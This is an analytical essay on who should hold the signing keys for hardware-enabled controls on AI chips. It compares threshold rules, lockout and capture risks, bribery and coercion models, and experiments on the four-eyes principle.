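Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs "speculative" and lists as open questions how to choose the signers and what to do when one doesn't respond. The fullest discussion of possible rules is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the part of the flexHEG study that deals with treaties. The signers there are major states or blocs. In the basic arrangement, all of them must approve any change to the rules. Each version expires after a period such as three months, but if the signers can't agree on a new one, a smaller group, perhaps a majority, can extend the current version.

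Under unanimity, a rule passes only if every signer thinks the danger justifies it. The drawback is that the most risk-tolerant signer sets the limit for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include a very tolerant one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a seat as one collective signer. Rule B makes each of three branches of government a collective signer. Each branch decides by two votes out of three, and all three branches must agree.

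However, a veto is less secure when a domestic institution holds it than when a major power does. A major power gets its veto by bargaining, and if the arrangement is later used against it, it may be able to go back to making unrestricted chips. A court or an opposition party can't make chips. It holds a key because a law or constitution gives it one, and a faction that can change the law may try to take the key away. The chips would still require the old signature until someone changed the list of signers, so the security of the veto depends largely on how hard that list is to change.

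The alternative to unanimity is a supermajority rule, which requires k of n votes and may give some states more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept one unless each had enough votes to block a rule alone. (They put that number at n − k, but blocking takes n − k + 1, because n − k refusals still leave k votes in favor.) If a state had no veto, the others could agree to throttle the type of chip it mainly uses or to force it to share its technology. It might accept that risk if it didn't know whether it would end up as the target or in the majority. That reasoning may suit domestic politics better than diplomacy, because parties that alternate in office have good reason to expect to be in both positions.

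Aarne and Petrie also consider giving a state's votes to several independent representatives, but expect states to make these representatives vote as a bloc. Agency officials are the domestic signers most exposed to this pressure. If one minister can instruct all three officials, the nine-signer example has only seven independent signers, one of whom casts three votes.

If a firmware version expires before the signers agree on its replacement, the chips shut down. Aarne and Petrie suggest short lifetimes at first, such as one month, so that the signers can fix early bugs quickly, and longer ones as the firmware settles. They also discuss doing without forced expiry. Owners would instead prove which version their chips were running, and other states would retaliate against those who fell behind. This is awkward between states, because one could delay an update until its rivals had installed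 it and avoid the new rule in the meantime. It looks more practical within a country, where a regulator can inspect a data centre and fine the owner, who can contest the fine in court. Without expiry, though, the regulator has weaker control over chips it can't find.

If versions do expire, requiring fewer signatures to renew them reduces the risk of lockout. Suppose any three of the nine signers can extend the current rules. A faction would then need seven signers to block renewal and force a shutdown, and the chance that seven or more are independently unavailable is only 0.0003%. The chance of at least three corrupt signers is much higher, at 5.3%, but they could use this power only to prolong rules that a larger group has already approved. Aarne and Petrie are most worried about a signer who has found a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to renew everyone else's.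 A defence ministry with exempt hardware would be in the same position.

Easy renewal does create an opening for secret double signing. Suppose the signers learn of a new danger and approve a stricter version. Three of them then quietly extend the old one for a favoured data centre, whose chips can't tell that a newer version exists. Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, none of them complete:

- Renewal could require more signers. If six approved the new version and renewal takes three, the three who extend the old one may simply be the people who voted against the change. If renewal takes five, at least two of them must have signed both versions. But five signers can then also block a renewal.
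- Chips could report which version they are running and refuse to go back to an older one. An owner could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit.
- Each signer's key could sit in secure hardware that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two versions for the same period. The details need more research.

Domestic investigators with a warrant can look for lost chips more easily than a foreign government can, as long as the faction doesn't control the investigators.

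For licences aimed at particular owners, the safest rule may be the reverse of the one for updates. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence could be valid if any one of several major states signed it, so that all of them would have to refuse before anyone was cut off. Within a state, any one branch could be enough, again by two votes of three. If the executive refused to license a newspaper's or an opponent's chips, two judges could license them directly instead of ordering an official to do it. This rule reverses Rule B's probabilities. With the same 10% figures, the chance that corrupt signers control all three branches and can cut someone off is 0.000022. The chance that they control at least one branch and can license a user who should not have a licence is 0.082. Whether to accept this tradeoff depends on whether it is worse to cut off a legitimate user or to license an illegitimate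 one.

A permanent baseline ruleset would lower the stakes of all these choices. Aarne and Petrie say it could make a separate renewal procedure unnecessary. It could also make a supermajority easier to accept, since a signer who lost a vote could fall back on the baseline. Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which authorities sign the most popular models as safe, and most chips that only run finished models need no licence. Inside a state, a lockout would then interrupt the development of new models, but hospitals and businesses could keep using the approved ones. A permanent baseline is technically difficult, and Aarne and Petrie don't expect early versions of flexHEG to support one.

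Finally, signers could be allowed only to loosen the rules. The easiest way to arrange this is to let owners decline updates, since they will install only the ones that give them more freedom. Owners would not have to fear a later rule that made their chips report to an authority. But the signers could not respond to new evidence of danger, add a licensing system later or force anyone to fix a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie can imagine this working after a serious accident, with a ban on all large computations followed by exceptions as particular uses prove safe. That sequence would be risky under domestic control, because every large user would start out needing an exception and a faction could grant exceptions to its friends. A loosening-only rule prevents this favouritism only if each exception applies to every chip.

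### Higher thresholds for more dangerous changes

A state can use different thresholds for different changes. Besides the larger majority for whole-system updates, Petrie and Aarne suggest a smaller one for changing a setting, such as a limit on computation, within a fixed range.

The Update Framework, an open standard for protecting software updates, already divides signing into tiers of roles, each with its own keys and threshold. The root role lists the keys for all the other roles, and its holders should keep the root keys offline. The targets role approves the software itself. The lowest tier is the timestamp role, whose key stays on a connected computer that automatically re-signs a short-lived statement. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that this statement lets users quickly notice if someone is withholding newer information. A thief who stole only the timestamp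 key could do little harm, because it can't approve software.

For the nine signers, the tiers might look like this:

| Action | Possible rule | Fewest signers who can capture it | Fewest signers who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the current rules | Any 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Change a setting within a fixed range | Any 5 (Rule A) | 5 | 5 |
| Issue a temporary emergency patch | Any 5, with at least 1 from each branch | 5 | 3 (a whole branch) |
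| Replace the rules | 2 from each branch (Rule B) | 6 | 2 in the same branch |
| Change the signers | 7, with at least 2 from each branch | 7 | 2 in the same branch |

Changing the signers must require the highest threshold because a faction that has replaced the other signers can meet any requirement in the table.

The same goes for the code that checks signatures. A full firmware update that could rewrite this code would let six signers do what the table reserves for seven. The chip would have to store the rules separately from this code and accept changes to the code only at the highest threshold.

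This top tier is also the most likely to lock, and the state needs it to replace signers who die or resign. It requires seven signatures, so three vacancies would leave too few signers to approve any replacement. Two vacancies in the same branch would also block replacements. The state would have to fill each vacancy promptly or approve successors' keys in advance.

The Update Framework protects handovers by requiring a new root list to meet the signature thresholds of both the old list and the new one. If the old threshold is two and the new one is three, the change needs signatures from at least two keys on the old list and three on the new one. The old signers authorize the change, and the new signers show that they hold working keys. This guards against a handover to keys that nobody can use, but not against a faction that already controls enough old keys to meet the old threshold. In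 that case, recovering safely is "nearly impossible", according to the standard.

Building the list permanently into hardware would prevent a takeover, but it would also make the list impossible to repair. In *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*, a discussion of the framework, Justin objects to a vehicle design that would have trusted its original root keys indefinitely. People often discover later that a key was weak or had been exposed. If enough of the original keys had come from the flawed software that the Debian operating system once used, anyone could have signed harmful updates for the whole fleet.

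Emergency patches are difficult because the public discussion, votes and waiting periods that protect against capture may also reveal a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it. AI is shortening the time attackers need to find one. ZKsync, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has faced this problem. For its ordinary upgrades, delegates vote, a security council reviews the result, and a separate body called the Guardians has three days to veto it. An emergency upgrade skips the vote but needs more signers: nine from the security council, five Guardians and three from the ZKsync Foundation. This process is already in use and resembles Rule B, in which no single body can act alone.

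OpenZeppelin's code review (2024) found that the 12-member council could also freeze the network before a fix was ready, for up to 12 hours with an adjustable number of signers or for up to seven days with nine. Lifting a freeze takes nine signers. An easy freeze makes sense when the danger is a thief emptying accounts, but on AI chips the freeze could itself be the attack. It would be safer to let a few signers pause a pending update for some days while the chips kept running under the current rules.

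In April 2026 the ZKsync Security Council (2026) proposed shrinking from 12 members to eight. It would have kept the 75% threshold for emergency upgrades, but capturing the council would have taken six members instead of nine, and blocking an upgrade would have taken three instead of four.

In exceptional circumstances, ZKsync can also use an emergency upgrade to add members to its security council. The high threshold for emergency upgrades limits the risk, but a policy key with an easier emergency route could not safely allow emergency changes to its signer list. A chip cannot judge whether a patch fixes a flaw, but it could limit which parts of its memory an emergency patch may alter, and it could discard the patch after two weeks unless the signers had approved it under the normal rule.

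### One signature for every chip

In January 2025, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a way to make favouritism technically difficult (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous, and preferred this to other strong measures if legal liability proved too weak. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needed three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Each signature would work on all devices, so the signers could keep every machine running or none, with no practical way to single one out.

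Buterin sees several advantages in the design. It would do developers little harm until someone used it to shut devices down. The nuisance of fetching a signature every week would discourage governments from extending it to home computers. And a signature common to all devices would make it hard to grant the exemptions that shutdowns ordered by law tend to acquire, particularly for armed forces.

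Other designs let the signers discriminate between chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes licence-checking blocks that each generate a random number and accept only a licence made for that number. This stops an owner from reusing a licence, but it also lets the authority refuse a particular chip. A signature that works on every chip needs some other protection against reuse, such as a date and a clock that the owner can't turn back.

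With domestic signers, the all-device signature would prevent some of the worst abuses. A ruling party could not license only its friends or switch off a rival's data centre by withholding its licence, because any copy of that week's signature would keep the rival running. Buterin adds that chips could be made to require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would also expose a secret extension of old rules.

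A three-of-three rule would not prevent a general shutdown, because any one signer could stop every chip in the country by withholding a signature, although a faction that did this would also damage the economy it hoped to govern. The rule also makes accidents matter more. If each of three bodies had a 10% chance of missing a given week, the weekly signature would fail 27% of the time. Using Rule A for the weekly signature would reduce this to 0.09%, or about 4.5% over a year, and making each signature last a month would give the signers time to recover from a missed week.

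The proposal also covers only permission to run. If the same chips accepted policy updates, a faction that could sign one could exempt listed devices, even though the weekly signature would still not distinguish between chips. The protection would last only if ordinary updates could not change the part of the chip that checked the weekly signature.

### How easy blocking should be

Aarne and Petrie give an argument for letting any signer halt the whole industry. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, its development arguably should have the continuing consent of all the main parties. The power to refuse would also give weaker parties some leverage to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits. The argument is stronger domestically in one respect, because a judge can decline to sign without anyone's help, whereas a ruling against the government depends on officials to carry it out.

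However, a signer who can stop everything can use that power to demand major concessions. The signer who would suffer least from a shutdown has the most leverage, even if others have better reasons for their position. Easy blocking can also reduce safety, since a single reluctant signer can stop a new restriction or the repair of a flaw. In Petrie's design, the public keys are part of the circuit, so if someone destroyed every matching private key, all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the private keys in different places, though each backup adds to the risk of theft.

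Much of this conflict disappears if the state sets separate signing thresholds for changing the rules and for keeping the chips running. In the table of tiers, two judges could block a new rule, but blocking a renewal would take seven signers. The judges could then protect the public against a bad update without being able to threaten every data centre with a shutdown. They would also have less power to force a change, because the old rules would continue if nobody agreed on new ones.

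This arrangement has a serious weakness, which is that a captured policy is hard to undo. If a faction controls six signers, two in each branch, for a single day, it can pass a policy that favours its own chips. Afterwards it needs only two loyal signers in one branch to block repeal, and three signers anywhere to keep renewing the policy. One remedy is to limit renewals to a period such as a year, after which the chips return to the baseline unless signers approve the policy again under the full signing rule. The deadline would give a blocking minority back some of its power to demand concessions, and how much would depend on how generous the baseline was.

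## What models of collusion and coercion predict

The figures for Rule A and Rule B assumed that each signer turns corrupt independently of the others. Party politics makes this doubtful, because a run of election victories can give one party the agencies, the legislature and eventually the courts. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one party controls all three branches and every signer does what it asks. In the remaining 95% of cases, each signer has the same independent 10% risk as before. The chance of capture is then:

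- Rule A: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00089 = 5.08%
- Rule B: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000022 = 5.00%

Rule B used to make capture about 40 times less likely, but now the two rules differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even requiring all nine signatures would leave a 5% risk.

The predicted risk falls if signers sometimes defy their own party. The table keeps the chance that one party controls every branch at 5% but varies the chance that each signer obeys that party, with each signer deciding independently.

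| Chance that each signer obeys | Capture under Rule A | Capture under any 7 of 9 | Capture under Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Switching from Rule A to Rule B achieves almost nothing if every signer obeys, but it cuts the risk to a quarter if half of them can be expected to refuse. A high threshold is therefore valuable mainly when some signers would refuse, so their independence matters more than their number.

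Honest mistakes can be correlated too. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont 2000) sets out a model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz in which two officials review a proposal. Suppose each official approves 10% of bad updates and rejects 10% of good ones. If both must approve, 1% of bad updates and 81% of good ones pass. If either can approve alone, 19% of bad updates and 99% of good ones pass. When the two kinds of error are equally likely, as here, requiring both approvals is better if the bad updates would do more total harm than the good ones would do good. But the 1% figure holds only if the officials judge independently. If both rely on one technician's summary, the share of bad updates that pass could be close to 10%.

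### Dividing what regulators know

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), the economists Laffont and Martimort found that splitting supervision among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture by the firm they supervise. Laffont later studied a closely related model with Mathieu Meleu.

In that model, a government buys a service from a monopoly whose costs may be high or low, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm can pretend to have high costs and keep the difference, say 100. The government hires regulators, who sometimes find proof that costs are low. They can hide the proof but cannot forge it, so the firm may pay them to keep quiet. Secret payments are risky and awkward, so suppose a bribe of 100 is worth only 50 to the regulator. The government can then prevent the deal by offering a reward of 50 for the proof.

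Now suppose there are two ways to investigate. When costs are low, both find proof 40% of the time, each is the only one to find it 20% of the time, and neither finds it the other 20%. A single regulator who uses both methods finds proof 80% of the time, so the government pays 40 in rewards on average.

Bribery is less attractive when each method has a separate regulator. If one regulator has found proof, there is a two-in-three chance (0.4/0.6) that the other has found it too. If the other reports it, the firm has nothing left to hide and pays no bribe. Silence is therefore worth 50 only one time in three, so an average reward of 16.7 is enough to make a regulator report. Each regulator finds proof 60% of the time, so the expected cost of rewarding both is 2 × 0.6 × 16.7 = 20, half as much as before.

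The saving depends on each regulator deciding about the bribe without knowing what the other has found. If they can share their findings first, they can negotiate a joint bribe for staying silent, and the cost returns to 40. This line of argument assumes that separated regulators will not collude, which Laffont calls its "major weakness". Regulators who supervise each other can easily trade favours. But secrets between them make a deal harder to reach, so some of the benefit may remain. Laffont and Martimort's result holds only for "safe" side deals, which the firm would accept whatever its costs. Hemsley (2016), in *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, finds that separating corruptible regulators is best when the projects they regulate are large.

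In this model, a single honest regulator can defeat an attempt to buy silence, but four honest signers out of nine cannot stop five corrupt ones under Rule A. The protection carries over to a policy key only if honest signers can expose a bad update as well as refuse to sign it. That is a reason to give every signer the full code, the list of affected devices, and a legal right to publish objections. Dividing the review by specialty would weaken the protection, because the government's saving in the model comes from cases where both regulators find the proof.

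In Laffont's model, voters who share in the firm's hidden profits are less in favour of separating regulators than voters who do not. Similarly, a party that expects to benefit from controlling the chips has little reason to divide the key, so parties would find it easier to agree to divide it before anyone knows which of them will be in power.

### How to bribe a committee for almost nothing

One might expect five officials to cost more to bribe than one. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that they can cost almost nothing. Suppose five signers decide by majority, and each would lose 10 if a harmful update passed. A briber offers each of them 0.01 for signing, plus another 10 if that signature turns out to be decisive. Each signer faces three possibilities:

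- At most one of the other four signs. The update fails either way, and signing earns 0.01.
- Three or four of the others sign. The update passes either way, and signing again earns 0.01.
- Exactly two of the others sign. Signing now causes a loss of 10 but earns 10.01.

Signing is better in every case, so all five sign. Four signatures would have been more than enough, so no single signature was decisive. The briber pays 0.05 in total for a decision that costs the signers 50.

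The signers cannot protect themselves by promising one another not to sign, because each would still gain by breaking the promise. An enforceable contract that fined anyone who signed would help, and Dal Bó suggests that political parties may serve this purpose by disciplining their members.

The scheme works only if the signers trust the briber to pay and the briber can see how each of them voted. It also assumes that the signers care about the result but feel no guilt about signing. Dal Bó offers it as a possible explanation for why some American interest groups receive benefits worth thousands of times what they spend on politics, though that pattern is not a test of the model. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* finds a similar effect with simpler bribes. People who think their vote is unlikely to matter will sell it for less, and the paper discusses the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who seems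 to have tried to persuade jurors that he had already bought the others.

The briber's scheme fails when the rule requires unanimity. If all five must sign, every signature on an approved update is decisive, so the briber owes each signer more than 10, or more than 50 in total. Rule A, Rule B and seven of nine are all vulnerable to the scheme, because if all nine sign, any one of them could have refused without changing the result.

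Unanimity is also the rule most prone to lockout, but a few incorruptible signers can have the same effect on bribery under a lower threshold. If a rule requires seven of nine signatures and two signers refuse all bribes, each of the other seven is decisive and the briber has to compensate them all. Under Rule B, one incorruptible signer in each branch is enough, while Rule A needs four.

Dal Bó also considers letting the committee switch to unanimity by a secret vote after it has heard the offers. In the five-member example, the briber could prevent the switch for about 10 if switching required all five votes, or about 30 if it required three. If any one member could demand unanimity, the briber would have to pay 50 for the harmful decision, but that member could also block good decisions. On an AI chip, the switch would have to happen before anyone signed, because an owner who already had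 three valid signatures could withhold the message that raised the threshold.

### Secret and public votes

Keeping votes secret raises the price of a bribe. A briber who can see only whether the update passed cannot reward decisive votes, so the surest approach is to promise three of the five signers slightly more than 10 each if it passes, for a total of just over 30.

The advantage of public votes is that citizens can punish a signer who approves a harmful update. If a punishment such as losing the post costs the signer an amount *c*, the briber has two options. He can pay all five signers slightly more than *c* and promise each another 10 for a decisive vote, or he can pay three of them about 10 + *c* each. The bribe therefore costs about 5*c* or 3(10 + *c*), whichever is lower. For secret votes, Dal Bó assumes that citizens would replace the whole committee after a bad decision, so the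 bribe costs 3(10 + *c*).

If *c* is 4, the briber pays about 20 when votes are public and 42 when they are secret. Once *c* reaches 15, the two prices are equal, and public voting becomes better because citizens can remove the corrupt signers and keep the honest ones. Dal Bó therefore recommends secrecy unless the pressure from accountability is both strong and well informed.

Even with a threshold signature, a signer could reveal their vote to a briber by letting the briber watch or by handing over a copy of the partial signature. A signer whose share is not locked in hardware could sell the share itself. Elections reduce this problem with polling booths, where voters cannot easily prove how they voted. Signers could vote in a similar booth and have a machine use the key according to the result, but whoever controlled the machine could ignore the vote.

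### Rival branches or rival parties

Party discipline may protect a committee from an outside briber, but it doesn't protect the key when the party itself wants it. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, expected officials to defend the powers of their own branch against the others. If they do, dividing a key among the three branches means that three independent groups protect it.

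Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes disputed this in a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article, "Separation of Parties, Not Powers". They argued that competition between parties supplies most of the rivalry Madison relied on. Legislators from the other party have strong reason to resist a president, but those whose careers depend on the president's success have little. The separation of powers would then be much weaker when one party holds all the branches than when different parties hold them.

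New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* supports this with three well-known clashes between Congress and the presidency: Watergate, the Church Committee's inquiry into the intelligence agencies, and the Iran-Contra affair. All three happened when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. Because these examples were selected, we can't tell from them how often a party has quietly restrained its own president. New America adds that when the courts checked the first Trump administration, the resistance came mainly from liberal justices.

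Some replies accept much of the description but reject the conclusion. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) agrees that parties check one another, but treats this as a breakdown of the system, because members of Congress should defend Congress's powers whoever is president. A writer in The New Republic warns against mistaking the weakness of Congress's current members for a weakness of the institution. Both replies allow for reform, but a key has to be safe with the officials who actually hold it.

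Elinson, in *The Merits of Faction*, notes that divided government has become more common while the presidency has grown more powerful, and argues that this undermines much conventional thinking about the separation of powers. If so, party rivalry may restrain presidents more often than pessimists expect. However, an occasional period of united government may be enough for a faction to capture a policy key, because a faction that replaces the other signers once can keep control after it loses an election.

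The effect also varies between countries. Stephen Gardbaum, in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, argues that party and electoral systems can combine powers that a constitution separates, or divide powers that it combines. A coalition government in which different parties run the ministries might therefore supply more independent signers than three formally separate branches run by one party.

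The table above depends on how often a signer would defy a party's order, which none of this work estimates. *Separation of Powers Metatheory* notes that the leading theories disagree even about how to model officials' motives. The safest course is to check a proposed signing rule against party control as well as branch control, and to ask how many signatures the largest party could gather from people who owe it their jobs.

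### Why coercion is different

Dal Bó's briber can pay signers but cannot punish them. A government can do both, which removes the protection unanimity gives against cheap bribery. Suppose all five signers must approve an update that would make each of them lose 10, and a minister credibly threatens to impose a loss of 11 on anyone who refuses. If the other four sign, the fifth loses 10 by signing and 11 by refusing. If someone else refuses, the update fails anyway, so the fifth loses nothing by signing and still loses 11 by refusing. All five therefore sign, and the minister never has to carry out the threat.

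A briber has to pay when the plan succeeds, whereas a coercer's burden comes mainly when it fails and people have to be punished in public. A government whose threats people believe can therefore coerce signers while rarely having to punish anyone. Coercion becomes politically risky when many signers refuse together, since dismissing or prosecuting them all may cause a scandal.

Signers differ in how much pressure they can withstand. One may be about to retire, while another may have debts or a relative in prison. A coercer can start with the easiest targets, so under Rule A only the five weakest of the nine signers matter, and even four signers who could not be coerced would not prevent capture. Three such signers would prevent it under a seven-of-nine rule, two in the same branch would under Rule B, and one would under unanimity.

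A coercer who wants a lockout also needs to pressure only the weakest signers, five under Rule A or three under a seven-of-nine rule. Such pressure is easier to hide, because a frightened signer can claim to be ill or to need more time to study the update.

A coercer who can dismiss signers can replace even the strong ones. If three in ten candidates for a post would obey, a minister who appoints them at random has an 83% chance of finding an obedient one within five attempts and a 97% chance within ten. A minister who selects for loyalty would find one sooner. If the minister can dismiss signers without limit, a higher threshold only delays capture.

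The key itself provides some resistance to replacing signers, because a new appointee can't sign until the chips accept a new list or the old signers reshare the key. Under the tiered rules described earlier, changing the signers takes seven signatures. A minister with four loyal signers could dismiss the other five but could not give their replacements working keys. The four could renew the existing rules but not replace them. This protection depends on the keys belonging to people rather than posts, because a new agency head would get any key stored on a device in the agency's safe on the first day.

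### Testing the defences

Staggered terms slow capture by appointment. If nine signers serve nine-year terms and one term ends each year, a party needs five years to fill the five seats required by Rule A and seven years to fill seven. Under Rule B, it needs six years if the vacancies rotate among the branches. If terms can't be renewed, the government also can't pressure signers by threatening not to reappoint them. But deaths and resignations can shorten the wait, and staggering does little if the government can dismiss signers early or frighten those already in office.

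Letting rival parties appoint signers addresses the risk of party control. If the opposition chooses three of the nine signers and an update needs seven signatures, the ruling party has to persuade at least one opposition appointee. The law would have to define the opposition carefully, because a dominant party could sponsor a friendly party to fill the seats. Two large parties could also trade favours, such as by exempting each other's allies while restricting a smaller competitor, which is the danger of mutual supervision that Laffont describes. The opposition's three signers could block every rule change, though not renewals if those needed fewer signatures.

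A delay before an update takes effect gives journalists, courts and the signers time to react, but it helps only if somebody can still stop the update. An owner could keep an objection from reaching the chip, so a stronger design would require the signers to approve the update twice, perhaps 30 days apart. The chip would reject the update without the second set of signatures. A coercer would then have to keep up the pressure for a month, and signers who had escaped it could refuse the second time, but a faction with lasting control could wait. The delay also slows urgent repairs, and it does not protect an owner whose licence the signers decline to renew.

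A public log would extend Buterin's idea of proof of publication from weekly signatures to the full text of every update. This would expose secret exemptions, but it would not stop a faction willing to act openly. Naming individual signers in the log would let a briber or coercer check who complied, which is the drawback Dal Bó's model predicts. A compromise is to publish the text and the names of the approving institutions at once and reveal individual votes some years later. This would protect signers from immediate reprisals but delay their accountability, and it works only if the signing system hides their votes in the meantime.

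A duress signal would let a threatened signer appear to cooperate while secretly raising an alarm. For example, a signer might have two PINs, one for normal use and one for emergencies. The emergency PIN would have to produce a valid signature, because anyone with the public key can detect a false one in a fraction of a second. It would also have to alert someone who was beyond the coercer's control and could still stop the update, so it works best with a delay before the update takes effect. A duress signal could defeat a kidnapper, but it is less useful against a minister who threatens a signer's career for months, since the signer has had plenty of chances to raise the alarm and may have been too afraid to. A signer could also abuse the emergency PIN to hold up an update that everyone else had freely approved.

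Domestic police can't reach shares held abroad, but those shares prevent capture only if there are enough of them. If seven of nine signatures are required, two foreign holders make no difference when a faction controls all seven signers at home. A third would leave the faction one signature short, but three foreign holders could also block any update. A state could limit this blocking power by requiring foreign approval only for changes to the rules or the signers, and letting domestic signers renew the existing rules alone. Even then, a foreign government could pressure the holders to block a rule it disliked, and the faction could threaten any relatives the holders had left behind.

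## What laboratory experiments show about requiring two approvers

The models of bribery and coercion assume signers who calculate their gains and losses. Economists and psychologists have tested how people behave by paying volunteers to play games that imitate bribery or fraud. Several games involve the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to approve a decision. Anti-corruption bodies often recommend this rule, but in one of the most detailed experiments it made corruption considerably more common.

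### Two officials and a briber

For *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) recruited 192 people in Munich. In each round, a briber could send an official up to 12 tokens, worth 5 cents each, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could keep the money and do nothing, or spend 4 tokens on a favour that earned the briber 16. The favour cost "the public" 24 tokens, taken from other participants' earnings or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The instructions never mentioned bribery. Players kept the same partners for ten rounds and earned €14.37 on average.

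In half the sessions, two officials had to decide together. Each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute. If they still could not agree, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto a dishonest one.

Lone officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If each official in a pair had independently agreed 25% of the time, pairs would have completed about 6%.

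The increase in corruption came after the officials' first choices. Both officials initially favoured the corrupt deal in 24% of cases with full bribes and 22% with split bribes, so pairs began no more corrupt than lone officials. But when the two disagreed, the one who favoured the deal prevailed 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% with split bribes, even though the other could have blocked it.

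The messages help explain this. Of 132 statements, 56% were about strategy, mostly that helping the briber now would bring more money later. Only 12%, or about 16 statements, mentioned the harm to others. In more than three-quarters of the cases where someone did, an argument about future profit followed, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal. These percentages are rough because the numbers are small.

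The comparison with policy keys is limited because corruption in the game depended on officials keeping a promise that no court would enforce. An official could earn more in any one round by taking the bribe and betraying the briber. Pairs managed this better than individuals. They rewarded large bribes and withheld the favour after small ones, which encouraged bribers to pay more. Someone buying a signed policy update needs less trust, because anyone with the public key can check the signature before paying. The finding that one official could easily talk the other out of a veto is more relevant to signers.

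### Approvers who cannot talk

Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found that groups of three were more corrupt than individuals, both in offering and in taking bribes. Group members could talk to each other and had to agree on a decision. The dataset, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students at universities in Germany and China.

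The result was different when partners could not communicate. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) added a second briber rather than a second official, and both bribers had to agree to pay. Adding the second briber made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

These experiments differ in too many ways to show that talking caused the difference. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested it directly by comparing pairs of officials who could chat for 30 seconds with pairs who could not. This was a student project with 177 participants, who received snacks instead of cash, and the harm to society was a torn sheet of blank paper. Its results are nevertheless easy to interpret:

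| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted an offered bribe | 50% | 52% |
| Bribes that both officials accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Bribes that both officials refused | 25% | 38% |

Without chat, each official accepted bribes about half the time, independently of the other, so requiring a second approver halved the number of successful bribes. Chat barely changed how often an individual accepted, but it made partners much more likely to make the same decision. That removed much of the protection, because a two-approver rule blocks a bribe whenever the approvers disagree. *Communication increases collaborative corruption*, the title of a 2024 paper, is also its conclusion.

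Randomly rotating the signers does not stop them from coordinating once they meet. In Horten's experiment, players changed partners at random every round, and half a minute of chat still made a difference. Rotation may help in other ways, such as by preventing long-term deals.

Uncertainty about the other approver can also deter a briber. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the rule significantly reduced corruption by making the outcome less certain. The benefit disappeared when the briber worked through an intermediary who knew the smallest bribe the official would accept. These results fit Laffont's model, in which regulators are cheaper to keep honest when they don't know what the others have found. With a policy key, a party organiser who knew every signer's ambitions and debts could act as such an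 intermediary.

### Pairs who profit together

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) studied pairs who could enrich themselves by lying, whereas in the bribery games someone outside the pair offers the money. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw the report, then privately rolled another die and reported its number. In the main version, each player earned the reported number in euros if the two reports matched, and nothing otherwise. The pairs played 20 rounds and received their earnings from one round chosen at random.

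Honest players would match in one round out of six. The experiment had 20 pairs for each pay arrangement and 36 people who worked alone, each rolling and reporting both dice.

| Pay arrangement | Rounds with matching reports |
|---|---|
| Both players earn the matching number | 81.5% |
| A earns the matching number, B earns €6 for any match | 76.5% |
| A earns the matching number, B earns €1 for any match | 61% |
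| One person plays both parts and earns the matching number | 55% |
| A earns the matching number, B earns €1 regardless | 41.5% |
| Expected from honest players | 16.7% |

Pairs who shared the profit lied more than people working alone. Paying B a fixed amount halved the number of matching reports, though B players still lied fairly often when only A could gain. Fixing A's pay instead had a similar effect, even though B still decided whether the reports matched. The results were much the same with students in Nottingham, and doubling the payments there made no detectable difference.

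This supports paying signers a fixed salary and banning them from owning shares in companies that an update could enrich. It also suggests that removing one signer's financial interest may make the other more honest, though party loyalty is harder to remove than a financial interest. None of these experiments gave the second approver a lasting interest in stopping the deal, as an opposition appointee might have, so they can't show how much such an interest would help.

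### Results from 123 treatments

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 34 papers on games in which groups could profit by lying, covering 21 games, 123 treatments (versions of a game with particular rules) and 10,923 participants. On a scale where 0% is honest reporting and 100% is the most profitable lie, the average treatment scored 36%. In shared-profit dice games like Weisel and Shalvi's, B players reported matches in 52% of rounds on average, so Weisel and Shalvi's 81.5% was unusually high.

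Several conditions went with more or less dishonesty:

- **Harm to outsiders:** groups scored about 17 percentage points lower when their lies cost other participants or a charity money.
- **Setting:** groups scored 47% in laboratories and 13% in the field.
- **Reward:** when group members reported one after another, dishonesty rose by 1.3 points for every extra dollar the group could earn.
- **Joint decisions:** groups who made one decision together scored 50%, against 33% for those who reported in turn, but the evidence for a real difference was borderline.
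- **Gender and age:** all-male groups scored 8 points higher than all-female groups, and each extra year of average age lowered the score by half a point.
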